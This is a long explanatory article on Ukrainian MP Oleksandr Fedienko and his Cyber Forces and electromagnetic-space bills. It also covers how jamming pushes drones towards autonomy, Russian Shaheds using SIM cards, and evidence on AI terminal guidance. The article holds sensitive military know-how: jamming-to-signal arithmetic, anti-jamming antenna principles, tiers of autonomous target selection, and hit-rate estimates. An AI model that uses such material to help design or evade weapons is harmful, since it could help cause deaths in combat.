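# Oleksandr Fedienko on artificial intelligence and autonomy in Ukraine's military drones

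## Who is Oleksandr Fedienko, and why does jamming push drones towards autonomy?

Oleksandr Fedienko is a member of Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, who specialises in cybersecurity and telecommunications. He belongs to Servant of the People, President Volodymyr Zelensky's party, and sits on the Committee on National Security, Defence and Intelligence, where he heads the cybersecurity subcommittee. He held that post by September 2024, according to Media Center Ukraine's *Fediienko warns fewer telecom operators could threaten information access in Ukraine* (2024). *Oleksandr Fediienco*, his undated author profile on the news site LIGA.net, also lists it. English-language pages spell his surname Fedienko, Fediienko, Fediyenko or Fediienco. Readers can easily mistake him for Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, whom journalists quote far more often on artificial intelligence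 in drones. Fedienko's remarks on drones mostly concern jamming and mobile networks.

Fedienko came to politics from the internet industry. On 1 November 2022 he described his background to a mailing list of RIPE NCC, the Amsterdam registry that allocates internet addresses across Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia. In that message, *Regarding information manipulation, regarding the situation with the transfer of IP addresses* (Fedienko, 2022), he wrote that he had started at an internet company around 1993, had built many such companies himself and had chaired the board of the Internet Association of Ukraine. He gave these credentials during a dispute in which he wanted the registry to halt transfers of Ukrainian addresses until it had a secure procedure. But the state news agency, Ukrinform, also describes him as a former head of the association in *Weaponization of stolen IP addresses*,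 an undated article from late 2025 at the earliest. In that article he said that Russian forces had tortured network operators in Kherson to get their addresses. He explained that an attack from a stolen address looks Ukrainian, much as a car with Ukrainian plates does when a Russian is driving it.

His other statements from before the drone debate also reflect an engineer's view. In February 2024, he described cyber conflict as a race between people who keep devising attacks and others who learn to counter them, according to *Oleksandr Fediienko* (2024), a note by the Verkhovna Rada's press service. At the September 2024 briefing, he argued that Ukrainians had stayed connected because the country has so many competing providers, and that tighter regulation would leave fewer of them.

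### The Cyber Forces bill

Fedienko is one of the initiators of draft law No. 12349, which would make Cyber Forces a separate branch of the Armed Forces under the Commander-in-Chief. SUD.UA's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine Prepare to Create Cyber Forces* (2026) gives the fullest account of the draft law. The new branch would carry out military cyber operations, gather intelligence in enemy networks to prepare for those operations, and protect the defence sector's own systems. It could enrol a reserve of civilian specialists, including foreigners and stateless people, who could work remotely from any country if ordered to. Staff who plan and run cyber defence would earn 1.8 times the basic salary for an equivalent military post. The president could award a bonus of 1,331,200 hryvnias, at 2026 rates, for a strategic operation aimed at preventing armed aggression against Ukraine.

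Fedienko distinguishes cyber defense from cyber forces, which he says carry out reconnaissance and, if necessary, offensive operations. "Cyber defense and cyber forces are two diametrically opposed things," he said on 9 October 2025, as quoted in Espreso's *Ukrainian parliament passes law establishing Cyber Forces* (2025).

Fedienko wants Ukraine to have cyber forces for deterrence. In Ukrinform's *MP*, an undated article that appears to predate the October 2025 vote, he argued that Ukraine has no nuclear potential or deterrent of its own and so "must develop alternative instruments", such as a cyber force. He added that conventional wars eventually end, while conflict in cyberspace goes on. He also noted that NATO recognised cyberspace as a domain of warfare in 2016, and claimed that this put cyberattacks on a level with nuclear weapons as an element of deterrence.

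That last step is too strong. NATO did recognise cyberspace as a domain at its Warsaw summit, and a serious enough cyberattack could trigger the alliance's collective defence clause, but neither point makes a cyberattack equivalent to a nuclear one. A state can also show its nuclear missiles without weakening them, but if it reveals a way into an enemy's network, the enemy can close it. Ukraine's existing cyber units have been attacking since February 2022. The serviceman Viktor Taran (2026), in *Кібервійська України воюють без закону* ("Ukraine's cyber troops are fighting without a law"), puts the direct damage to Russia at $220 million in 2025 alone, and the indirect damage at more than $1.5 billion. If those figures are right, the units are useful, but they have not stopped Russia from fighting, and it is hard to see how a new legal status would change that.

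Fedienko's second argument, which is more modest and probably better, is that a single command would synchronise Ukrainian institutions' operations in cyberspace. These institutions sometimes compete with one another instead of countering the enemy, he said in remarks published in June 2026 in BlackSeaNews' *Україна отримала доступ до Резерву кібербезпеки ЄС* ("Ukraine has gained access to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve"). Critics doubt that this particular command would help. Iryna Herashchenko, whose European Solidarity faction abstained in October 2025, called the bill more populist than useful and predicted more chaos in mobilisation. Mariana Bezuhla, another deputy, says she supports cyber forces but opposes another headquarters for the Commander-in-Chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, who could send disobedient specialists to the infantry.

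The bill is still not law. It reached parliament in December 2024, and on 9 October 2025, 255 deputies backed its general basis at first reading, though Espreso's headline that day announced a law. In January, the staff of the National Security and Defense Council, which coordinates security policy under the president, held a meeting to speed up work on the text, according to the council's *Coordination meeting to align positions on Draft Law of Ukraine No. 12349* (2026). By 26 February the General Staff had announced a final version, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Draft law on CyberForces prepared for second reading* (2026). On 30 April Fedienko told the chamber that a fellow deputy had filed 1,000 amendments to delay the vote. Bezuhla shouted that he was lying and tried to snatch a paper from his hands, as shown on video and reported in UNN's *Bezugla attacked Fedienko during a speech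 in the Verkhovna Rada, video*. The defence committee has since recommended adoption in full. On 10 November 2026 Taran was still complaining that the bill had stalled, while a bill on Space Forces, which do not yet exist, had just passed its first reading.

One task the bill gives the Cyber Forces directly concerns drones. They would weaken the enemy through operations in the electromagnetic spectrum as well as in computer networks. Fedienko also treats the spectrum as territory to defend in another bill, *Про внесення змін до деяких законів України* ("On Amendments to Certain Laws of Ukraine"), which would add electromagnetic space to the Law on Defence.

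### What jamming does to a drone

Electronic warfare is the use of radio signals to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's equipment, and the defence against this. It matters in Ukraine because drones are cheap. The 7th Air Assault Corps' *Artificial Intelligence and Space Technologies* (2025) estimates that five drones, at up to $3,000 each, can destroy a tank worth several million dollars. Shooting down every drone is difficult, and jamming the radio link to its pilot is often cheaper.

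Jamming typically targets FPV ("first-person view") drones, which are small, cheap aircraft. The pilot sees through the drone's camera and often crashes it into its target with an explosive charge. A radio control link carries the pilot's stick movements to the drone many times a second, and a radio video link carries the camera picture back to the pilot's goggles. Many drones also use satellite navigation signals to find their position.

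Jamming means drowning out one of these signals with stronger radio noise, and the result depends on the signal:

- **Control.** The receiver is on the drone, so the noise has to reach the drone. Once the commands no longer get through, the aircraft falls back on a preset routine, which may mean cutting its motors or holding its last course.
- **Video.** The receiver is beside the pilot, so the noise has to reach the pilot's antenna. An analogue picture dissolves into snow and a digital one freezes. The drone may still obey, but the pilot is now flying blind.
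- **Satellite navigation.** The satellites orbit some 20,000 kilometres up and their signals arrive extremely weak, so a modest jammer can cover a wide area. A stronger false signal can also feed the drone a wrong position, a trick called spoofing. An FPV pilot who steers by camera may hardly notice. The loss matters much more to a Shahed, the long-range one-way attack drone of Iranian design that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities and on which Fedienko has also commented.

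Distance decides much of the contest over the control link. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so for similar antennas the ratio of noise to signal at the drone is

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

Here P_J and P_S are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and d_J and d_S are the drone's distances from each. If a pilot with a 1-watt transmitter attacks a truck 5 kilometres away that carries a 10-watt jammer, and the link fails once noise equals signal, the pilot loses the drone about 1.2 kilometres after take-off.

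If the link hops between frequencies, the jammer has to spread its power over a band a hundred times wider than the signal. Only a tenth of a watt then falls on the signal at any moment, and the link holds until the drone is about 1.2 kilometres from the truck. These are round numbers for an idealised case, and real antennas and receivers change them considerably. The geometry is harder to overcome, because a drone that attacks a jammer flies towards the noise and away from its pilot. The link is therefore weakest at the end of the flight, when the pilot most needs it. Terrain makes this worse, because a drone diving towards the ground often drops behind trees or a ridge and loses its line of sight to the pilot.

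### Three ways around the jammer

Changing frequencies is the oldest answer to jamming. Besides hopping within a band, engineers can move the links to a band that the enemy's jammers do not cover. This works until the other side finds the new frequency and builds jammers for it, much like the race that Fedienko described in cyberspace. Each move also makes the defender's job harder, because jamming more bands takes more power, more antennas and more money.

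A fibre-optic cable replaces the radio links. The drone carries a spool of hair-thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it and transmits commands and video as light. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fibre, and the drone sends out no control or video signal for the enemy to locate. But the spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries, the fibre can snag or break, and the drone can fly no further than the fibre's length.

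Onboard autonomy removes the need for a link. Autonomy here means the share of a drone's tasks (navigating, finding, choosing and striking a target) that it performs without a human. Much of it depends on machine vision, software that recognises or follows objects in a camera image. A drone that compares the ground below with stored pictures can navigate without satellites, and one that keeps a truck in the centre of its image can hit the truck without a pilot. The software can also fail, for example by losing the truck behind smoke or following the wrong one.

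Jamming does not make autonomy inevitable, because a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable resists the same jammers and leaves a pilot in charge until impact. The pressure towards autonomy is greatest where fibre doesn't help. A drone cannot trail a cable for hundreds of kilometres, and a pilot who steers by hand can attack with only one drone at a time.

### The ladder of autonomy

Manufacturers and armies divide up autonomy in different ways, and real drones mix the levels. Four rungs are enough to follow the argument.

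| Task | Piloted drone | Terminal guidance | Drone proposes, human approves | Drone selects its own target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying to the area | Pilot | Pilot | Drone | Drone |
| Finding a target | Pilot | Pilot | Drone | Drone |
| Choosing it | Pilot | Pilot | Human, from the drone's proposals | Drone, within limits a human sets |
| Steering the last stretch | Pilot | Drone | Drone | Drone |
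| Link must last until | Impact | Target lock | Approval | Launch |

In the earlier truck example, a human pilot flies the drone the 5 kilometres, spots the truck on the road, judges that it is military, decides to attack and steers the drone into it. If a civilian steps out of the cab, the pilot can pull away if both links still work. If the jammer cuts the control link 1.2 kilometres out, the attack most likely fails.

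Terminal guidance is automatic steering over the last stretch of flight, after a target has been chosen. The pilot flies the drone as before up to the edge of the jamming, then marks the truck on the video and hands control to the software, which tracks the truck and steers towards it. At 100 kilometres an hour, the remaining 1.2 kilometres take about 43 seconds. During that time the pilot may have no picture and no way to call off the attack, even though the pilot chose the truck.

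At the next level of autonomy, the drone flies the route and searches the road by itself. Its software marks the truck as a likely target and sends back an image. The human only has to look at the image and say yes or no. This requires a working link at that moment, so designers must decide whether the drone should abort or continue without an answer if the link is jammed.

At the highest level of autonomy, a drone attacks without waiting for a human to confirm the target. Before launch, the human sets an area, a type of target and perhaps a time limit, and the software then picks out a particular truck from whatever is on the road. Jamming the drone's links has no effect because it does not need them. The human has authorised an attack on military trucks in that area and may never see the one the drone hits.

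Swarming is separate from a drone's level of autonomy. A swarm is several drones that share information and divide a task among themselves, with one person or none directing them. They may or may not wait for a human to approve each target. If they share information by radio, jammers have another link to attack.

Human control, the requirement that a person makes or can stop the decision to use lethal force, weakens as drones become more autonomous. With terminal guidance, a person has still decided to hit a particular truck, even if nobody can stop the drone in its last 43 seconds. If a drone selects its own target and has no working link, no person has chosen that target or can intervene between launch and the moment the drone strikes or runs out of power.

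## What has Fedienko said and proposed on drones, jamming and AI?

Fedienko's most detailed remarks on drones concern how Shaheds navigate. In May 2025 he responded on Facebook to an article in The Economist, which had reported that artificial intelligence guided the newest Shaheds and that they connected to Ukrainian mobile networks and no longer depended on satellite navigation. *"Shaheeds" are no longer jammed by electronic warfare*, an article on the Ukrainian technology news site dev.ua, does not clearly separate the magazine's claims from his comments. The claim about AI comes from The Economist, while the comments dev.ua quotes from Fedienko are about SIM cards, antennas and mobile operators.

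### Can a Shahed navigate by mobile network?

Fedienko suspected that Shaheds "somehow live inside mobile operators" while they fly over Ukraine. To connect to a mobile network, a drone needs a modem and a SIM, which identifies the subscriber and holds a secret key that proves the identity. He wrote that the SIM could be a plastic card, an e-SIM or a software SIM. Someone has to buy a plastic card and get it to the factory. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU detains FSB agents who supplied ruscists with Ukrainian SIM cards for kamikaze drones*, two residents of Kyiv region bought Ukrainian cards and posted them to accomplices in the European Union, who sent them on to drone factories in Tatarstan. An e-SIM is a chip inside the device that downloads an operator's profile over the internet, and a software SIM stores the same data in a program instead of a separate chip. Neither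 needs a courier, but someone still has to obtain a subscription.

Fedienko wrote that with this equipment the drones "can already fly on A-GPS", or assisted GPS. An ordinary satellite receiver has to decode the satellites' orbits from their faint signals, which takes around half a minute in good conditions. In A-GPS, the mobile network sends the orbits, the time and a rough position, so the receiver knows which satellites to look for and can lock on faster. The receiver still needs the satellites' signals to work out its position, so a strong enough jammer will defeat it.

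A device can also estimate its position from mobile masts alone. Another dev.ua article on the post describes A-GPS this way, giving the example of a driver whose navigation keeps working in a tunnel. Jamming satellite signals does not affect this method, but the method is imprecise. The device calculates its distance from a mast using the travel time of a radio signal, so a timing error of a millionth of a second shifts the estimate by 300 metres. A Shahed might use such an estimate to detect that it has drifted off course, but it could not reliably hit a particular building that way.

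This matters for Fedienko's next claim, that there was now "no point" in fitting CRPA antennas, which are expensive. A CRPA (controlled reception pattern antenna) protects satellite reception from jamming by combining the signals of several small antennas. If two antennas are half a wavelength apart, about 9.5 centimetres for the main civilian GPS signal, a satellite directly overhead is equally far from both, so its waves arrive in step and adding the two signals makes them stronger. Noise from a jammer off to one side, in line with the two antennas, reaches one of them half a cycle late, so crests meet troughs and the noise cancels out. A processor can cancel noise from other directions by adjusting the delay and strength of each signal before adding them. With N antennas, it can cancel noise from up to N − 1 jammers in different directions.

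Russia evidently still considered these antennas useful. *Russia Equips Shahed-136 Drones With Mobile Communication Modules*, an article by the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, reports that a Shahed that came down on the night of 17 June 2025, about three weeks after the post, carried a CRPA with 16 elements. Militarnyi estimates that Ukraine would need at least 16 separate stations working together to feed such an antenna false satellite signals, which is consistent with the N − 1 rule. Russia would probably not have fitted bigger antennas to protect satellite navigation if mobile networks had replaced it.

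"I don't know if this is true or not," Fedienko wrote, adding that if it was, it would explain why Russian operators switch off their mobile networks during air alerts. Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer who raises money for drones, had suggested selling SIM cards only to buyers who show a passport. Fedienko replied that neither this nor closing Telegram, the messaging service, would solve the problem systematically, but that switching off mobile data was probably "a matter of time".

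### What the SIM cards were doing

Two Ukrainian specialists rejected The Economist's account, Komersant reported in *People's deputies against drones* (2025). Serhiy Beskrestnov, a military radio expert known as "Flash", said that Shaheds had no artificial intelligence, still navigated by satellite, and did not receive commands through Telegram or send video over Ukrainian mobile networks. They carried a tracker that reported the drone's position, speed and altitude through a Telegram bot (an automated account). Ukrainian investigators had found hundreds, if not thousands, of modems and SIM cards in wreckage. Beskrestnov said jamming had become less effective because of new CRPA antennas with 8 to 12 elements, which Fedienko had called pointless. He agreed with Fedienko about passports, though, because Russia could register any number of SIM cards to people in occupied territory.

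Andriy Kovalenko, who heads the state Center for Countering Disinformation, was also dismissive. He said that some Shaheds had carried cameras and flown under remote control since the previous year, and that Ukraine was still shooting them down. That contradicts Beskrestnov, who said that Shaheds could not be remotely controlled at all. Kovalenko may have been referring to a few drones with a dedicated radio link, and Beskrestnov to the ordinary model.

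In the post, Fedienko described the internet mainly as a channel for sending information to the drone or receiving measurements from it, with Telegram as the display. In later remarks, which 112.ua quotes in *Ukrainian SIM cards in 'Shaheds'*, he said an operator could also control the drone remotely through an application like Telegram, by sending commands to the autopilot, starting or stopping the engine, and changing the route or speed. This is technically possible if the modem is wired to the autopilot. An expert whom dev.ua quotes in another article said it was not. According to the expert, the tracker consisted of two modems, four external antennas and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and could only transmit the drone's location and the state of its engine.

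Even a tracker helps Russia avoid air defences. If several drones stop reporting near the same village, an air defence team is probably nearby, and the next wave can fly around it. LIGA.net's *Ukraine considers restricting mobile Internet in areas targeted by Russian "Shahed" drones* describes this use of the data and dates the first known Shahed with a modem and a Ukrainian SIM to November 2023, about eighteen months before Fedienko's post. *Russian drones use Ukrainian SIMs for flight guidance* (Luo, 2023) reported the discovery of cards from Kyivstar, a large Ukrainian operator, and cited the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, which believed that the cards helped Russia steer the drones.

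By around April 2026, the claim about remote control looked less far-fetched. Ukrinform's *Russian Shahed drones equipped with SIM cards whose roaming blocked in Ukraine* reports that Beskrestnov, who had become an adviser to the defence minister, said every Shahed now carried a SIM card from the Russian operator Tele2, ordered in special batches for the factories. Euromaidan Press, covering the same statement, reports that the cards allow remote control and live video, among other things. Ukraine had blocked Tele2 roaming, so Russia sent the drones along Ukraine's western borders. Fedienko may have been early about remote control, though he still looks wrong about the antennas.

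### AI in Russian drones

The Economist's claim about AI has some support, because Russia did begin using AI to choose targets, though the evidence concerns other drones. In early July 2026 Beskrestnov reported that Russian forces had started to use autonomous drones on a large scale, naming two types, the V2U and the Molniya. The journalist Maryna Achkasova (2026) collected the evidence in *"Роботи-вбивці літатимуть у небі"* ("Killer robots will fly in the sky"), an article for the news site GORDON that also draws on reporting by The New York Times. On 6 July one such drone, targeting a filling station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, failed to get round an apartment block, hit a wall that people were sheltering beside, and exploded, killing three of them.

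Achkasova calls the AI system experimental, which is hard to reconcile with Beskrestnov's talk of large-scale use. Either way, the deaths in Zaporizhzhia do not show that The Economist was right about Shaheds in May 2025. But any reassurance a reader might have drawn from Beskrestnov's rebuttal is out of date, because fourteen months after he said that Shaheds had no AI, he was warning about other Russian drones that did. He has also forecast that Ukraine could soon face constant attacks by cruise missiles with optical guidance, according to dev.ua, and jamming satellite navigation would not stop these missiles.

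Autonomous drones can still use a mobile network. Investigators have found modems for Ukrainian networks on two Russian drones, the V2U and the Gerbera, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine's General Staff Plans to Restrict Mobile Internet During Russian Attacks*. Even if such a drone can attack without a link, its makers may want to know where it went and what it saw. Cutting off mobile data would deny them that information but would not stop the attack.

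Fedienko has made no known public remark on AI targeting, terminal guidance, swarms or how much autonomy a drone should have. His closest comment, reported by dev.ua in an article on cyber defence, is that modern warfare includes cyber operations that can affect drones. He was complaining that his fellow deputies understand land and water but find digital security "a dark forest".

### The dispute with the mobile operators

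Fedienko demanded that mobile operators help stop Shaheds from using their networks. In the May post he said that the defence committee had long been working on ways to do this, and that some operators were not cooperating. He announced a committee meeting on the Ukrainian SIM cards in Shaheds, following an earlier meeting on how to locate and block the cards. He warned that if the operators ignored the new meeting's decisions, parliament would consider changing the law without them, 112.ua reports. He also told the BBC that parliament was ready to consider limiting mobile internet in areas where Shaheds had been detected.

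Blocking individual SIM cards is the less drastic measure, and a Shahed should be easy to spot. Jack Watling, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, says there is "something rather suspicious about a mobile phone traveling at 350 kmph". He adds in United24 Media's *Russia Uses SIM Cards in Attack Drones* that an operator can cut off such a phone only if it works well with the security services. This supports Fedienko's complaint, at least in principle. Most operators stayed out of the public argument or gave what dev.ua, in *Inside from a mobile operator*, calls dry comments. One was that subscribers' SIM cards could not interfere with the operation of a network, which did not address the concern that drones were using the network.

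Limiting mobile internet would affect everyone in the area, including people who use their phones to follow air raid warnings. Its effect on drones would depend on what they transmit. A tracker that reports 100 bytes every second needs less than one kilobit per second, while even poor video needs several hundred. Slowing the network would therefore cut off a remote pilot's video but leave the tracker working. Andrii Hnatov, the chief of the General Staff, seems to have had this in mind when he discussed the military's own plan for restrictions. Militarnyi quotes him as saying that slower mobile internet might sometimes help against drones that a pilot flies by camera, and that the decision would depend on what investigators found in the wreckage.

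### Draft law 13140

Two months before the post, on 28 March 2025, Fedienko and other deputies introduced draft law No. 13140 on electromagnetic space. Ukrainian law currently regulates radio waves, up to 3,000 gigahertz. The bill would extend military powers to the whole electromagnetic spectrum, including infrared, visible light, X-rays and gamma rays. According to the explanatory note that Fedienko signed, the bill's main aim is to give the armed forces legal grounds for operations across the spectrum, including jamming and directed-energy weapons, which damage targets with a beam. A later commentary by the bill's supporters puts countering enemy drones first among its uses.

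The bill defines electromagnetic space as the parts of outer space, air, land, water and cyberspace where electromagnetic waves travel "without an artificial waveguide". A glass fibre is an artificial waveguide, so the cable of a fibre-optic drone falls outside this definition.

The bill would change five laws, and most of the new powers would go to the General Staff:

- It would organise electromagnetic warfare, which covers intelligence, interference with the enemy and protection of Ukraine's own equipment.
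- It would control the use of electromagnetic space during a "special period", the legal term for mobilisation and wartime.
- Civil servants liable for military service who directly support electromagnetic warfare would be exempt from call-up, the defence committee's draft conclusion notes.

Under martial law or a state of emergency, the state could also temporarily restrict any electromagnetic equipment, whoever owned it. SUD.UA's *Electronic Warfare Units Will Receive New Status and Powers* (2026) adds that another state's blockade of Ukraine's electromagnetic space would count as armed aggression. The Law on Defence already treats a blockade of ports, coasts or airspace this way.

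The bill's effect on units that already jam drones is less clear. Ukraine's forces have been jamming throughout the war and have a main directorate for electronic and cyber warfare. Petro Yatsuk, an expert in the bill's working group, told the committee that the law provides only for protection and so leaves systematic jamming without a legal basis. Parliament's digital transformation committee disagreed in its conclusion of May 2025, pointing out that the General Staff already decides which military transmitters may operate in Ukraine and that the government can already restrict radio equipment under martial law without a new statute. If that is right, the bill's main practical value is legal protection for officers who use newer weapons such as lasers.

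### Objections to the bill, and the reply

In September 2025, parliament's expert office, which reviews draft laws, questioned whether electromagnetic space was a separate space, since the bill defined it as part of the others. The office also asked how anyone could mark out a combat zone in a space without borders, or use weapons to keep that space inviolable. It also found that new terms such as "electromagnetic means" duplicated existing ones.

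The supporters answered point by point in a commentary attached to a letter from Fedienko. They argued that a physical space has four dimensions (latitude, longitude, height or depth, and time). Electromagnetic space adds frequency, power and signal structure, so it overlaps with the physical spaces without duplicating them. For borders, they proposed a measurable limit on how much radio power may cross the state border or the front line in a given band. As a precedent, they said the USSR had treated excessive interference with its missile warning radars at Sevastopol and Mukachevo as an act of aggression. On terminology, they said a laser or a night-vision device is electromagnetic equipment but not radio equipment.

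The reply on borders is good, because engineers can measure power at a line on the map. The argument from authority is weaker. In the covering letter, *Щодо висновку ГНЕУ до ЗП 13140* ("On the expert office's conclusion on draft law 13140"), Fedienko wrote that the objections rested on NATO documents more than ten years old. But according to the attached commentary, the office cited an American strategy from 2022 and a European Union document from 2021. Fedienko also told the committee in June 2026 that NATO's leadership had recognised the spectrum as a separate, sixth domain of warfare by 2023. His supporters' commentary contradicts this by describing NATO as still treating the spectrum as a scale of frequencies, with changes at its headquarters unfinished. The American manual it quotes also distinguishes the spectrum from the physical domains, calling it a "maneuver space".

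In *Електромагнітний простір у сфері оборони* (2025) ("Electromagnetic space in the field of defence"), Yatsuk, Pampukha, Tyshchuk and others reviewed the existing definitions and found no agreed approach.

Telas, an association of leading mobile operators, also objected to the bill. In April 2025 it complained that the bill conflicted with the European Union's telecommunications rules, which Ukraine has undertaken to adopt. It also noted that the articles of the North Atlantic Treaty that Fedienko had cited do not mention electromagnetic space. The digital transformation committee shared the concern about European rules and wanted the military provisions moved to defence legislation. The telecommunications regulator supported the bill but asked for it to distinguish "electromagnetic space" from "radio spectrum".

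### The committee meeting of June 2026

The defence committee took up the bill on 5 June 2026, more than fourteen months after its introduction. Fedienko said that radio waves were only a small part of the spectrum, most of which was still not covered by legislation. He conceded that the bill was "not directly for today" and was more likely a law for the future. His supporters had defended its immediate entry into force, arguing that the war made it urgent.

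The transcript suggests that few members felt able to test the technical case. Roman Kostenko, the committee's secretary, asked whether other countries had put the concept into law or only into strategies. Fedienko could cite only an American strategy from 2020, and Yatsuk named France as the one country with a law. Yatsuk also said that a single concept of electromagnetic space should cover systems such as fibre-optic lines, although the bill's definition leaves them out. The General Staff supported a first reading on condition that its April 2025 comments were taken into account, including requests to clarify "electromagnetic space" and "electromagnetic warfare". All 13 members who voted backed the bill. Fedienko then acknowledged that the scientists' terms might have been hard to follow, and Kostenko answered that the members simply trusted him. Iryna Friz, another member, asked for a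 presentation that other deputies could understand, and Fedienko agreed to prepare one.

Fedienko's colleague Fedir Venislavskyi made the most concrete point about drones. He said that FPV drones are now the main threat to tanks and armoured vehicles, and that they depend on electronics that an electromagnetic weapon could destroy. If such a weapon were cheap enough, armour could return to the battlefield. It would also work against drones that steer themselves, because it burns out their circuits whether or not they have a radio link. Venislavskyi added that Ukraine hardly ever tests its own new weapons for resistance to electromagnetic effects, and he wanted the bill to make testing compulsory. Fedienko promised that the working group would consider every proposal before the second reading.

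The committee recommended that parliament adopt the bill at first reading and chose Fedienko to present it. No plenary vote appears to have followed by early December 2026. A separate bill, No. 16210, would let the military put jammers on private land and the roofs of apartment blocks without the owners' consent, as Alla Dunina (2026) reports in *Військові отримають доступ до приватної власності* ("The military will gain access to private property").

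## How well do AI guidance and swarming work in Ukrainian drones?

Ukrainian units already use terminal guidance in combat. At this level of autonomy, a pilot chooses the target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch. It is hard to say how often this succeeds, because nearly every published figure comes from people who make, buy or promote the drones.

### From marking a target to hitting it

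Manufacturers interviewed for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said VGI-9 is one of the most widely used Ukrainian guidance systems. An enlarged picture in the corner of the screen helps the pilot search for a target. Once the pilot marks a vehicle, the software stores its outline and looks for it in each new frame. If the vehicle drifts left in the picture, the software steers the drone left, and it keeps correcting until impact. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, uses one algorithm to track the target and another to fly the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's boundary. Its module, a camera with a small computer board, costs about $50 to $100.

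None of these steps needs a radio link. CSIS reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A pilot who marks the target from 500 metres can lose the link within that radius, and the drone will still continue towards the target. If the link survives, the pilot can still adjust the aim, for instance towards the thinner armour of a tank.

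But if the link fails before the pilot has marked anything, the software has nothing to follow. In the earlier truck example, the jammer cut the link 1.2 kilometres out, so a pilot who needed to be within 500 metres to recognise the truck could not have marked it. VGI-9 partly addresses this with a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area, but this doesn't help if the target is inside that area.

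Guidance also helps when there is no jamming but a hill blocks the link or the signal is slow. CSIS puts the delay at two to three seconds. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour travels 28 to 42 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering toward where the truck was.

### What still goes wrong

Cheap cameras cause much of the trouble. If a picture is W pixels wide and covers an angle θ, an object of width L at distance d fills roughly

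n = (L × W) / (2d × tan(θ/2))

pixels. With a picture 640 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees, a truck 6 metres long fills about 19 pixels at 100 metres and only 4 at 500 metres. Zoom or a sharper sensor improves this, but the arithmetic helps to explain a complaint that one drone manufacturer made to the journalists Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko for *Robot war is delayed*, a 2025 article on the Ukrainian site Mezha. The manufacturer said that FPV cameras were not good enough to recognise targets at 500 metres, and that guidance coped badly with moving ones. Darkness, fog, rain and snow make the picture worse still.

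The software can also lose a target after locking on to it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

Decoys and camouflage are a harder problem, and the evidence on them conflicts. CSIS says AI spots disguises that fool the human eye, but it also lists inflatable tanks and camouflage among the most pressing difficulties for target recognition. Igor Raikov, a platoon commander in the Khartiia brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that the Russians hid their equipment so well that only a person could identify and mark it.

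The software will usually bring the drone to the tank, but it can't be relied on to strike the weak spot the pilot wants to hit. A unit may therefore record a hit on a tank that the tank's crew can later repair.

### The sceptics and the estimates of 2025

Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko found little sign that guided FPV drones were in wide use, a year after the first videos had raised hopes of defeating Russian jammers. The manufacturer who complained about cameras had tested the technology for almost two years and said it worked "mediocrely" on almost everyone's drones, though better on long-range fixed-wing ones. Soldiers and factories were putting more effort into fibre-optic drones. On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War also concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale. It drew partly on their Mezha article, so the two sources are not fully independent, but purchase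 figures also suggest limited use. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one for every 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

CSIS was much more positive about the drones that did have guidance. It reported that autonomous navigation, including guidance over the last stretch of the flight, raised the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but their agreement is weaker evidence than measured results would be, and the companies had products to sell.

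The hit rate without AI guidance is also uncertain. CSIS says guidance improves the rate three to four times, which fits a rise from 20 to 70 percent, but a rise from 10 to 80 percent would be eightfold. Frontline operators told CSIS that most FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. If skilled pilots flew many of the guided drones, some of the improvement is due to their skill. According to the journalist Scott Nover, Max Makarchuk of Brave1, the Ukrainian state's defence technology cluster, told Reuters in 2024 that AI could raise hit rates to 80 percent, from 30 to 50 percent, which would roughly double them.

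The sceptics and the optimists could both be right, because a guided drone has to do two things:

P(hit) = P(lock) × P(hit after lock)

Suppose that the software hits 80 percent of the targets it locks on to, but only half the drones get close enough for a lock. Then 40 percent of launches end in a hit. Comparing the software's hit rate after a lock with a piloted drone's hit rate from launch makes the software look better than it is. Much of the scepticism was about whether drones would get a lock at all. One Ukrainian operator told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that a drone wouldn't reach its target under jamming, but still used guidance because the chances without it were much lower.

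The army has good reason to buy guidance without knowing whether the real figure is 40 percent or 80, because even a small gain would cover the expense. If a drone costs $500 and the module adds $75, the cost per hit stays the same when the hit rate rises from 15 percent to just over 17 percent, and any further improvement lowers it.

### The evidence of 2026

In 2026 the defence ministry and Brave1 tested guidance against moving targets and at distances of 500 metres, two of the weaknesses the manufacturer had described. Seven companies took part, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six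 companies passed, and the organisers recommended their systems for procurement.

This is better evidence than the interviews, because every company faced the same task under the same rules. It is still a small test. If a system hits with probability p, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = 3p² − 2p³

which comes to 78 percent for a system that hits 70 percent of the time. Six passes out of seven therefore fit the CSIS estimate well. But seven systems that each hit only 60 percent of the time would produce at least six passes almost a quarter of the time. The ministry announced the passes and not the number of hits, which would have narrowed this down.

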